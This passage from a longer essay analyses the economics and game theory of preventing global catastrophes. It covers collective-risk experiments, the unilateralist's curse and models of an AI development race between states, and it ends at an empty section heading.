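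They add that, on the cautious figures, a $1 trillion programme for the same 0.1-point reduction would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a coalition that shared the cost. With the less cautious value of life and discount rate, the reduction is worth about $1.6 trillion to the United States, which could then pay for the programme by itself. Whether cooperation is needed can therefore depend on an accounting convention as well as on the facts about the risk.

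A calculation that counts only a country's own citizens omits most of the people at risk. Reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save at least 5 million lives worldwide on average, and fewer than 4 per cent of them would be American. Governments do sometimes count foreigners. Shulman and Thornley note that the Biden administration included harm to people abroad when it estimated the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide.

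If the United States spends less on preventing catastrophes than its own citizens' interests justify, free-riding between states can't be the main reason, because the extra spending would be worthwhile for Americans even if no other country contributed. The obstacles would have to be domestic, such as voters who don't reward politicians for preventing disasters, and advocates would need to persuade only one government, without a treaty. This conclusion depends on Shulman and Thornley's numbers, but it shows that a public good can be in short supply without much strategic interaction between countries.

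Shulman and Thornley think governments should do little more for people not yet born than ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports. Voters would reject a policy that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad, because it would impose heavy burdens on the present generation. They argue that cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as such a policy. The difference lies mainly in measures such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation, which would do little for most people alive today. They would have governments fund these only as far as present citizens are willing to pay.

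### How the chance of loss affects cooperation

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, studied what people do when a shared disaster is likely but not certain. Groups of six played for ten rounds. Each player started with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund each round. If the fund reached €120, the players kept the money they had not contributed, and the experimenters spent the fund on a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, the players lost their remaining money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the treatment.

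Half of the ten groups facing a 90 per cent risk reached the target, and the others narrowly missed it. Only one group in ten succeeded at 50 per cent, and none did at 10 per cent.

Groups failed for different reasons at different levels of risk. If every player contributed an equal share of the target, €20, each kept €20. If nobody contributed, each player could expect to keep €4 at a 90 per cent risk, €20 at 50 per cent and €36 at 10 per cent. Apart from the value of the advertisement, a group facing a 10 per cent risk therefore did better by ignoring the target. At 90 per cent, everyone gained if the group succeeded, and a player whose five partners had contributed a total of €100 would do best to add the last €20. But if the partners had contributed much less, any further contribution would be wasted. Groups at this level of risk therefore faced a coordination problem, and half of them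 failed to solve it.

Cooperation against existential risk can be worthwhile even though most estimates of the risk are far below 50 per cent. The players at 10 per cent had to give up half their money to avoid a one-in-ten chance of losing the rest. If the target had been €12 instead of €120, each would have paid €2 and kept €38, more than the €36 they could expect by doing nothing. At a 10 per cent risk, cooperating gave a higher expected payoff whenever an equal share was less than €4. For real risks too, whether prevention is worthwhile depends on the probability, the size of the loss and the cost of prevention together. A risk of one in 10,000 was enough to justify the $10 billion programme.

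Later experiments have used the same game with players who, like countries, differ in wealth. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018) repeated the 90 per cent treatment as a baseline and compared it with games in which players started with different amounts, from €20 to €60. Poorer players made the larger sacrifices. The title of *When Fairness Is Not Enough* (2023), a study of the same kind of game, also refers to "the disproportionate contributions of the poor". A group can therefore reach its target by dividing the burden in a way that poorer countries might refuse in real negotiations.

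Communication also helped groups in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020). They did better when players could tell each other how they felt about the game and what they expected, even if they came from different cultures. Committed free-riders ignored these messages, but cooperative players became more willing to keep contributing after the group had fallen behind. This helps when a few generous members can still get the group to its target, but it would help less where a single defector can make the whole effort fail.

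### Known and uncertain thresholds

The players in these games always knew how much they had to collect. Countries trying to avoid a climate threshold, such as the collapse of a polar ice sheet, know only a range in which the threshold may lie. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) compared the two situations in an experiment with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, who played in groups of ten.

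Each student in a group of ten could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. The cheap chips represented ordinary emission cuts and the expensive ones represented removing carbon dioxide from the air, although the students didn't know the game was about climate. Each member received €0.05 for every chip the group bought, but lost €15 if the group bought fewer chips than a threshold. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, neither of which was binding. Each student also had €20 that they couldn't spend in the game, so that nobody would end up in debt.

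In the first treatment, the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. In the second, the threshold was still 150, but chance set the loss between €10 and €20. In the third, the loss was €15, but chance set the threshold between 100 and 200. In the fourth, chance set both. A spinning wheel determined the uncertain values after the students had bought their chips. Ten groups played each treatment.

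Eight of the ten groups avoided the loss when the threshold and the size of the loss were both certain, and all ten did when only the size of the loss was uncertain. Groups bought an average of 151 chips in the first case and 156 in the second. When only the threshold was uncertain, the average fell to 77, well below the lowest possible threshold, and only one of the ten groups had any chance of avoiding the loss, at 7 per cent. When both were uncertain, three groups had chances of 9, 14 and 20 per cent, and the rest had none. All four groups that had a chance suffered the loss after the wheel was spun.

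The students facing an uncertain threshold proposed higher targets, about 166 chips compared with about 150, and pledged slightly more. But 82 per cent of them then contributed less than they had pledged, whereas 98 per cent of those who knew both values contributed at least as much as they had pledged. Barrett and Dannenberg see the same pattern in climate diplomacy. In the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, countries agreed to keep warming below 2°C and then pledged cuts that were too small to do so.

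An example without uncertainty helps show why uncertainty has this effect. A student's group needs exactly 150 chips, and her nine partners buy 15 each. Buying the last 15 costs her €6, of which she gets €0.75 back through the €0.05 payments, and it saves her €15. If she buys even one chip fewer, she loses the €15, so she has no reason to free-ride. The same would be true of each of her partners, provided they all expect the others to buy their share.

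When the threshold may lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, each chip in that range reduces the chance of loss by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, and the payment brings the chip's return to €0.20. The group can't get past 100 chips unless somebody buys expensive ones, which cost €1 each, so the buyer loses €0.80 on each. If everyone reasons this way, the total falls back to 100 chips. The cheap chips then no longer reduce the risk either, and because each costs €0.10 and returns €0.05, members stop buying those too. Yet each expensive chip is worth €2 to the ten members together. They would have ended with €30 each if they had bought all 200 chips, compared with €16 if they had bought none.

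Uncertainty about the size of the loss doesn't cause this, because the average loss is still €15 and one missing chip still triggers the loss. Only about a third of the students with an uncertain threshold bought nothing, as the argument implies they should, and slightly more bought exactly ten chips, presumably the cheap ones.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) then asked how much uncertainty makes cooperation fail. If the threshold may lie anywhere in a range of R chips, the last chip reduces the chance of loss by 1/R. That chip is worth buying if 15/R + 0.05 is at least 1, that is, if R is at most about 15.8.

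| Threshold | Value of the last chip to its buyer (cost €1) | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups with a threshold between 145 and 155 each had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding the loss. With a threshold between 140 and 160, every group suffered the loss. The first and last rows match the 2012 results so closely that they probably describe the same groups, which would leave only the three rows between them as new evidence. The change still occurs where the theory predicts.

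The result is discouraging for climate scientists, because even the great scientific achievement of narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 would not save any group in this game. Barrett and Dannenberg add that early warnings of a real threshold may be wrong, or may come too late for emission cuts to work. They prefer treaties that change the incentives directly. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer restricts trade with countries that stay outside it, so a country gains by joining as long as the others join. A treaty on oil pollution from ships also changed incentives, by setting a technical standard for tankers that became more valuable to each country as more countries adopted it.

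No experiment, including these two, has used stakes high enough to show convincingly what would happen if the loss were extinction, but the formula gives some reason for optimism. The widest range of possible thresholds that allows cooperation is proportional to the loss. If the students had stood to lose €95 instead of €15, the last chip would have been worth €1 even with a threshold anywhere between 100 and 200. Governments that believed an existential catastrophe was at stake, and valued their citizens' lives at the usual rates, could therefore have good reason to cooperate despite great uncertainty about the threshold.

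The successful treatments also had little room for error. In each of the two groups that failed with a known threshold, one student contributed much less than pledged, which makes two students out of 200. If each member of a group of 100 had the same 1 per cent chance of doing so, and the group aimed exactly for the threshold, it would fail 63 per cent of the time. Groups could protect themselves by aiming higher, as several did, but each member would then have an incentive to contribute less and use up the margin.

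### The unilateralist's curse

Shared safety can fail even if nobody wants to free-ride. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several actors who care only about the common good and can each take a step that affects everyone. For example, twenty countries might each be able to cool the planet by spraying sulphates into the upper atmosphere. Each estimates for itself whether this would do more good than harm. If one decides in favour, the spraying goes ahead even if the other nineteen decide against it.

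If each of N actors has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful act to be safe, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at 10 per cent, this is 41 per cent for five actors and 88 per cent for twenty. This can happen even if nobody is reckless or biased, because the actor with the most favourable estimate decides the outcome, and the more actors there are, the more that estimate tends to exceed the true value. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to have overestimated what the item is worth.

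One historical example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same but had not. He reportedly thought a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The probability of error depends on how bad the act is and how hard it is to judge. Suppose estimates vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 1. If an act's true value is minus 1, each actor has a 16 per cent chance of thinking it beneficial, and the chance that at least one of four actors proceeds is about half. If the true value is minus 3, the chance that any of twenty actors proceeds is less than 3 per cent. The unilateralist's curse is therefore mild for obviously terrible acts but severe where the harm is small or hard to estimate, and a small chance of an enormous catastrophe is very hard to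 estimate.

The formula also depends heavily on the actors making errors independently. If twenty governments all followed the same scientific adviser, the chance that at least one went wrong would be 10 per cent, the same as for one government. If they relied on four independent advisers, it would be 34 per cent. Real actors read much of the same research, so 88 per cent is probably too high for twenty of them. But shared errors also make agreement less reassuring, because twenty governments repeating one adviser's opinion provide no more evidence than the adviser alone.

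#### Remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which asks well-meaning actors to become less likely to act alone, by just enough to remove the bias. One of the three ways they suggest to do this is for the actors to share their evidence and try to agree. Some disagreements survive discussion, however, and if the question is whether to publish the recipe for a pathogen, sharing may itself be the dangerous act.

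Actors can also adjust their own estimates. An actor that favours an act but learns that four others oppose it should suspect that its own judgement is wrong. If harmful and beneficial acts are equally common and each actor is right nine times in ten, the chance that the lone supporter is right is 1 in 730. Even without hearing from the others, an actor can reason that its decision matters only if nobody else proceeds, and so require a higher estimate of the act's value before acting. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, the value of a proposed act is as likely to be positive as negative and has a standard deviation of 1, as do the errors in actors' estimates. If there are two actors, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54. If there are four, the threshold rises to 1.

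The third approach is for actors to keep their own opinions but leave the decision to a group, an institution or one of the actors. Even letting the tallest decide would remove the bias, but Bostrom and colleagues instead recommend following existing laws and customs where these restrain lone action, and otherwise holding a majority vote, or imagining one if a real vote is impossible. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines.

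With five actors who each misjudge an act, in either direction, 10 per cent of the time, the rules compare as follows.

| Who decides | A harmful act goes ahead | A beneficial act goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one actor | 41% | nearly 100% |
| One actor chosen in advance | 10% | 90% |
| A majority | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| All five, by unanimous vote | 0.001% | 59% |

Requiring unanimity reverses the curse, because any one actor can block a beneficial act. Bostrom and colleagues give the vetoes of the permanent members of the UN Security Council as an example, although some reflect national interests. For most decisions, a majority vote is clearly better. But if harmful and beneficial acts are equally common, unanimity becomes better once the harm is more than about 47 times the benefit. An existential catastrophe could easily be that much worse than the loss of a useful technology. Independent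 judgment matters here too, because a vote cannot correct an error that all five actors share.

#### Objections

Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle might have led to bad results in the past. Most people with access to the Pentagon Papers presumably thought it wrong to leak them, so the principle would have required Daniel Ellsberg, whose leak revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, to keep quiet. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on LessWrong, adds the examples of Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who made his colleagues wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 treated a missile warning as a false alarm. The post argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and the habit of following others already hold back people who would act alone, so another rule in favour of conformity would do more harm than good.

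Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures. They also argue that the curse could have done good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority, but still do harm where that deference has weakened, as it may have in science. History is also limited as evidence about existential risk, because nobody would be left to record a lone act that caused extinction. Petrov's case supports caution more than acting alone. He declined to pass on a warning that might have led to nuclear war, and a rule favouring the safer choice over the usual one would have required the same decision.

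*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong 2016) accepts the theory but argues that society often makes the curse harmless. A chemist who is too optimistic about a new malaria drug should still send it on, because later trials exist to find the side effects. Most business ventures fail, yet the public benefits when people try. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for small chances of extreme harm, for badly regulated activities and for new technologies. He cites research that makes flu viruses more dangerous, which scientists defended with safety reviews designed for ordinary experiments. He thought future AI, though not the AI of 2016, would belong to all three groups. These areas have no later trial to catch a mistake, so his argument narrows where the curse applies but does not make it less important for existential risk.

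Commenters on the LessWrong post also objected that the model requires everyone to have the same aims. Galileo and the Catholic Church had different aims, so their dispute was not just about the facts. Shulman and Thornley expect that, all else equal, the developers who most underestimate the dangers of an AI system will be the most likely to deploy it. If those developers also stand to profit, they will accept risks that they would reject if they were acting for the public, and a majority vote among them won't correct this. Bostrom and colleagues ask whether such a vote should include everyone the act would affect. They imagine a project that three actors could carry out. Two of them favour it, but almost all of the millions of people it would affect oppose it.

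## How the probability of catastrophe changes a race

Two otherwise opposed rivals may both want to avoid a disaster that would destroy them, but how far this restrains them depends on how likely they think the disaster is. The LessWrong post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, which applied simple games to nuclear weapons, also models the race to superintelligence. Its formulas let us calculate the probability of disaster at which racing stops being the dominant choice.

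### A race with one shared disaster

In the model, two actors each decide once whether to race to build superintelligence. If neither races, nothing changes and each gets 0. An actor that wins safely gets W, and the loser gets L, which is usually negative because the winner dominates the loser. With probability p, the winner loses control of its AI and both get D, a large negative number. If both race, each is equally likely to win. The model assumes that p is the same whether one actor races or both do.

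With the letters used earlier for the four payoffs (so that capital P is a payoff and small p a probability), this gives:

- both restrain: R = 0
- race alone: T = (1 − p)W + pD
- restrain alone: S = (1 − p)L + pD
- both race: P = (1 − p)(W + L)/2 + pD

If its rival races, an actor compares P with S. Both carry the same risk of disaster, but P is greater by (1 − p)(W − L)/2, so racing is the better response unless disaster is certain. If its rival shows restraint, the actor compares T with 0. Racing is then better only if (1 − p)W is greater than p|D|, where |D| is the size of the loss, or equivalently if p is less than W / (W + |D|).

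This threshold depends only on how bad ruin is compared with how good victory is. If ruin is as bad as victory is good, racing against a restrained rival is worthwhile until p reaches 50 per cent. The threshold falls to 10 per cent if ruin is 9 times as bad as victory is good, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

Suppose, for illustration, that W is 10, L is −4 and D is −90. Then T is 10 − 100p, P is 3 − 93p and S is −4 − 86p.

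| Probability of disaster | Race alone (T) | Both race (P) | Restrain alone (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.0 | 1.1 | −5.7 | Deadlock |
| 5% | 5.0 | −1.7 | −8.3 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 11% | −1.0 | −7.2 | −13.5 | Stag Hunt |
| 20% | −10.0 | −15.6 | −21.2 | Stag Hunt |
| 50% | −40.0 | −43.5 | −47.0 | Stag Hunt |

The game changes from Deadlock to a Prisoner's Dilemma at a probability of about 3.2 per cent, where P falls below 0, and to a Stag Hunt at 10 per cent, where T falls below 0. Deadlock occurs here because the winner gains more than the loser loses, so a race without a catastrophe is worth 3 to each side on average. The post's main version assumes that the winner gains exactly what the loser loses, so L = −W. A mutual race then brings no average gain, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma at any probability below the threshold.

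A treaty needs much weaker penalties when the probability of catastrophe is just below the threshold than when it is far below. At 5 per cent, an actor gains 5 by racing against a restrained rival, so only a penalty of more than 5 would stop it. At 9 per cent it gains 1, so a loss of trade that is trivial compared with winning might turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt.

The post presents its calculation as a reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued on social media that deterrence cannot work for AGI as it does for nuclear weapons. A state can build a bomb without using it, but on the view Ash was addressing, building AGI already amounts to using it. A state that held back while its rival secretly built an aligned AGI could not retaliate. Ash concluded that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". That figure is right if ruin is no worse than victory is good,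 and too high if ruin is worse. His fear of losing does not affect the threshold, because L appears in neither of the payoffs that an actor compares when its rival shows restraint, but it does affect how much an actor has to trust its rival.

### How sure an actor must be of its rival

In a Stag Hunt each actor wants to do what the other does, so its decision depends on the probability q it assigns to the other's restraint. By restraining instead of racing, an actor avoids a loss of |T| if the other restrains too, and gives up P − S if the other races. Restraint is therefore better if q|T| > (1 − q)(P − S), or equivalently if q > (P − S) / (P − S + |T|).

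With the illustrative payoffs, racing gains an actor P − S = 7(1 − p) if its rival races and loses it |T| = 100p − 10 if the rival holds back. At an 11 per cent probability of disaster, these are 6.23 and 1, so the actor needs to be 86 per cent sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. At 20 per cent it needs to be 36 per cent sure, and at 50 per cent only 8 per cent sure. A state that puts the risk at 50 per cent should therefore hold back even if it thinks its rival will very probably race, because racing would gain it only 3.5 if the rival races and lose it 40 if the rival does not.

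If losing the race were as bad as extinction, as Ash worries, L would also be −90, and an actor facing a 20 per cent risk would need to be 80 per cent sure that its rival would hold back, instead of 36 per cent. The game would still be a Stag Hunt and a treaty could still hold, but inspectors would have to provide far more assurance.

An actor that is ahead also needs more assurance than one that is behind. Suppose one side would win a mutual race four times in five. With a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe and L again at −4, this leader needs to be 47 per cent sure that the laggard will hold back, while the laggard needs to be only 18 per cent sure that the leader will. The leader gives up a likely victory by holding back, whereas the laggard would probably have lost anyway.

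Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use this kind of reasoning to argue that inspections need not be perfect. A race to superintelligence would require huge data centres, which satellites can see, and whistleblowers and auditors could supply further evidence. If this evidence made a state 90% sure that its rival was complying, that would be enough to justify restraint in every Stag Hunt in the table above. They concede that control would become harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to use much less computing power.

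They get one detail wrong when they write that the required confidence falls as the gap in value between mutual restraint and a mutual race widens. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for restraining alone. (Their table has to be read with the column player's payoff first; in the usual order it would describe Harmony.) With these payoffs, a state needs to be 11 per cent sure that its rival will show restraint. If racing alone were worth 9.9 instead of 2, it would need to be 91 per cent sure, although the gap between mutual restraint and a mutual race would not have changed. A negotiator therefore has to convince each side not only that a mutual race would be terrible, but also that racing alone would be much worse for it than mutual restraint.

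### Models with other boundaries

The RAND report by Abraham and colleagues is named after only one of the two games its model can produce. In the model, AGI is certain to arrive, and each of two countries chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first country to succeed gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both payoffs fall by c, the expected harm from misuse, loss of control or war.

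Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if this gain is greater than c and a Stag Hunt if it is smaller. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2, the gain is 2.4. If a catastrophe would also reduce each country's payoff by 100, the game becomes a Stag Hunt once the probability of catastrophe exceeds 2.4 per cent. A country then does better by holding back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is at least 2.4/c. That threshold is 80 per cent if the probability of catastrophe is 3 per cent (c = 3), and 10 per cent if it is 24 per cent (c = 24).

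The boundary is this low because a country that keeps to the baseline still has an even chance of coming first if its rival does the same, so accelerating gains it only part of the prize. In the LessWrong model, restraint means giving up the whole prize. The RAND model also has no deadlock, because two countries that both accelerate have the same chances as if neither had, and they also incur c. Estimates of the level of danger at which cooperation becomes possible can therefore differ simply because "restraint" means a ban in one model and a slower pace in another.

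Abraham and colleagues then let the countries invest round after round until AGI arrives, earning something from ordinary AI in the meantime. If each country must choose one pace and keep to it, expectations about when AGI will arrive affect whether restraint holds, though the report does not spell out how. In the example, when c is 2, accelerating alone brings a net gain of 0.4. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, mutual restraint holds as long as the baseline pace earns at least 0.044 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, the difference has to be at least 0.4. Believing that AGI is close therefore makes restraint harder to maintain, because the final payoffs count for more. When c is 3, accelerating alone brings a net loss of 0.6, and the effect is reversed. Restraint then holds even if accelerating alone earns up to 0.067 more per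 round when the chance is 10 per cent, or up to 0.6 more when it is 50 per cent.

Countries that can see each other's choices can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other side breaks the agreement. This threat can support restraint if both countries do better per round when both stay at the baseline than when both accelerate, and if AGI is far enough away for the lost benefits to matter. The threat gives no protection against a country that accelerates and reaches AGI in the same round, because the game is then over.

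*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, assumes that the United States and China are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but in equilibrium they sabotage each other. This assumption is reasonable if the probability of catastrophe is below the threshold, but it can't serve as evidence that the probability is that low.

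#### States that care only about survival

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a Stag Hunt without estimating any probability. In the LessWrong model, their assumption that states put survival first means setting W to 0, since a state that wins merely stays safe. The threshold is then also 0, so any risk of disaster makes a state prefer mutual restraint. This explains their claim that the argument works even if the preference is mild.

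A state that sees a risk of catastrophe may still go ahead. In one example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own, whether or not China keeps control. Stopping therefore seems twice as dangerous as going ahead, so the United States goes ahead. It would stop if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would hold back.

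They also list ways a race could end badly other than loss of control. A rival might attack the project before it is complete, and a government or company that controlled superintelligence might overthrow democracy at home. If a state regards all of these as ruin, its p is the chance that at least one happens. Risks of 4, 5 and 3 per cent, each well under a 10 per cent threshold, give a combined risk of 11.5 per cent if they are independent.

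An advocate of racing also cannot raise W without limit while leaving p unchanged. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage only if its abilities grew too fast for rivals to catch up, which is also when it would be hardest to keep under control. The most valuable victory may therefore be the most dangerous to pursue. The simple model leaves out this link because it treats W and p as separate numbers. The RAND model does the same with its rewards and c, as Abraham and colleagues acknowledge.

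#### When the leader pauses and the laggard does not

Most of the models so far treat the two sides as equals. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) give one country a lead. Each country either races or pauses to make its system safe, which slows it down. If a country races and wins, its superintelligence has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues hold that probability fixed and ask how bad a catastrophe must be, relative to a safe win, which is worth 1, before each country prefers to pause.

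The table gives the results of the formulas in their appendix for their first illustration, in which the winner takes everything and luck plays a small part. The left-hand column measures the lead by the leader's chance of winning when both countries make the same choice.

| Leader's chance | Both race | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
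| 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 88% | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

Roussel and colleagues call the four regimes Preemption, Trust, Subversion and Safe Harmony. A model of equal rivals cannot produce Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. In the bottom row, with a cost of 2, the leader wins 88 per cent of the time if both race, but with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. If it pauses while the laggard races, it wins 62 per cent of the time, and safely, so its expected payoff is 0.51 rather than 0.45. When the leader pauses, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent and its payoff from 0.12 to 0.21. Neither would gain by changing its choice alone. The two differ in the model only in how far ahead they are, though an observer who saw the leader pause and the laggard race might attribute this to better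 values on the leader's side.

A country that pauses in this model can still win, as can one that keeps to the baseline pace in the RAND model. "Pause" therefore means something closer to careful development than to the ban the paper was meant to defend. In the LessWrong model, restraint means not building. With a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe in that model, a catastrophe would have to be 5.7 times as bad as winning is good before an actor stopped racing against a restrained rival. For equal countries in the pause model, the figure is 1.6.

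Two other inputs move the boundaries. Racing becomes less attractive if the loser keeps some of the benefits, or if there is more of what Roussel and colleagues call technological uncertainty. Doubling this uncertainty lowers the boundaries for equal countries from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. In their formulas, it measures how much luck affects who wins, so raising it makes a head start or a burst of speed count for less. They describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but somebody always wins in the formulas.

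They then argue that states are moving towards the regimes with a pause, because people see the danger as greater than they used to. Much of their evidence is open letters and opinion polls from 2023, and the AI safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. These show growing concern among researchers, voters and some officials, but the payoffs in the model are those of the people who decide whether a country races. Many of the polls are also about how likely a catastrophe is. The model holds that probability constant, and raising it does not have the same effect as raising the cost, because in the formulas a racer willing to take more risk also moves faster. If the risk from racing is 30 per cent instead of 15, a mutual pause between equal countries can hold once the cost reaches only 0.6, but neither would pause against a rival that races until the cost reaches 21. More alarm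 would then make trust more useful, but countries would still need that trust in order to pause.

### Whether speed pays at all

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI experts, has argued for several years that hurrying may not be in AI companies' own interests. In her 2026 essay, she compares them to cities that each rush to pull a wooden horse through the gates before their enemies can get one, without knowing whether it holds treasure or soldiers. The other cities' rush does not prove that a horse is worth having.

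Grace (2022) had already worked out a small version of the argument in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Building costs 1, and a side that builds alone takes the other's wealth of 10. If building is safe, building alone brings 9, and the game is an arms race in which both sides build. If building always destroys everything, building alone brings −11, and neither side has a reason to build. If the chance of disaster is 50%, building alone brings −1, building when the other side also builds brings −6, and holding back while the other side builds brings −10, so each side does best to copy the other.

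Under her payoffs, building against a restrained rival stops being worthwhile when the probability of catastrophe reaches 45 per cent. At 90 per cent, building isn't worthwhile even against a rival that builds, because the likely survivors are too few to justify the effort. Restraint is then dominant, and the game is Harmony. The LessWrong model has no such region because it assumes building takes no effort, so even a tiny chance of winning makes building worthwhile. In a Harmony, a government that wants others to hold back only has to convince them of the facts, without promising them anything. Grace's example of this sort of coordination is that nearly everyone avoids eating sand without needing a treaty.

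The percentages don't apply to real AI, and Grace says she made them up. In a less obvious example from her spreadsheet, the player does best to put all its effort into safety, even for selfish reasons, although the conditions seem to favour racing. Unaligned AGI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and the same chance of locking the world into something mediocre. The rival puts all its effort into speed and, even if its AI is aligned, has a 5 per cent chance of using it poorly. The player can work on speed and win half the time, or work on safety and certainly lose, but half of the safety it achieves also protects the rival's system.

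In a rough calculation, a player does more good by working on safety than on speed. Safety work cuts the chance of doom from 7 per cent to 3.5 per cent. Working on speed gives the player an even chance of replacing a rival who has a 5 per cent chance of handling the future badly, which cuts the chance of that lesser harm by 2.5 percentage points. The argument assumes that the rival uses the player's safety work and that the player thinks a future under the rival would be nearly as good as one under itself. A player who thought the rival's victory would itself be a disaster would choose speed. Grace describes these models as probably not very good, and claims only that the answer is far from obvious.

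In a 2023 article for *Time*, she pointed out that society's payoffs can differ from a company's. Most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, so W and L are nearly the same for them, but founders, researchers and investors may care a lot. The people who decide whether to race can therefore find it worthwhile even when nearly everyone else who bears the risk has almost nothing to gain.

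### What the actors believe

An actor's choice depends on how likely it believes catastrophe to be, even if that belief is wrong. Suppose the true risk is 20 per cent, and one government believes this while its rival believes the risk is 5 per cent. With the illustrative payoffs, the rival believes it is in a Prisoner's Dilemma and will race. If the better-informed government knows this, it will race too. One actor's underestimate of the risk is therefore enough to start a race, even though both would have held back had they known the true figure.

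Doubt about the rival's beliefs can have the same effect. A government that puts the risk at 20 per cent needs to be at least 36 per cent sure of its rival's restraint to hold back itself. If it thinks there is only a 30 per cent chance that its rival takes the danger seriously enough to want restraint, it will race, even if the rival shares its fears. This is a reason for governments to state their fears openly, and to notice when others do. The LessWrong post mentions a speech in which Xi Jinping referred to the risk of losing control of AI, though its author is unsure how much to read into it.

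Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. A leader who dismissed superintelligence would have no special reason to race for it rather than compete in ordinary AI. The leader most inclined to race is one who believes superintelligence would bring great benefits but doesn't believe it is dangerous. The paper also quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which mentions only the benefits.

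The people who run the companies express more concern. According to the LessWrong post, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have given probabilities of 10 per cent or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI calls the risk "not zero" and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thinks it "probably non-negligible". The post infers that cooperation is possible given what these executives believe. Amodei and Musk reach the threshold if ruin is at least nine times as bad for them as victory is good. Altman and Hassabis have not given a probability, so the inference cannot be checked for them.

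#### How much winning is worth

Leaders might put the ratio of |D| to W below nine to one, even though that figure may already look low for a comparison with human extinction. A commenter on the post observed that the winner might shape the whole future according to its own values, which could make W as large as |D|. The commenter added that building superintelligence quickly might give an almost endless life to someone who would otherwise die of old age. A leader who thought like this and cared mainly about himself would have little to lose. The post's author replied that government leaders probably don't consider life extension, but that company executives might.

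Leaders may also dislike the result of mutual restraint. If one country expects to decline while nobody builds superintelligence, so that mutual restraint is worth −5 to it instead of 0, its threshold in the illustrative model rises from 10 to 15 per cent, while its rival's stays at 10. At a risk of 12 per cent, the rival would keep to a treaty, but the first country would do so only if the rival offered it something in return, such as a share in the benefits of safer AI.

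#### An unknown probability

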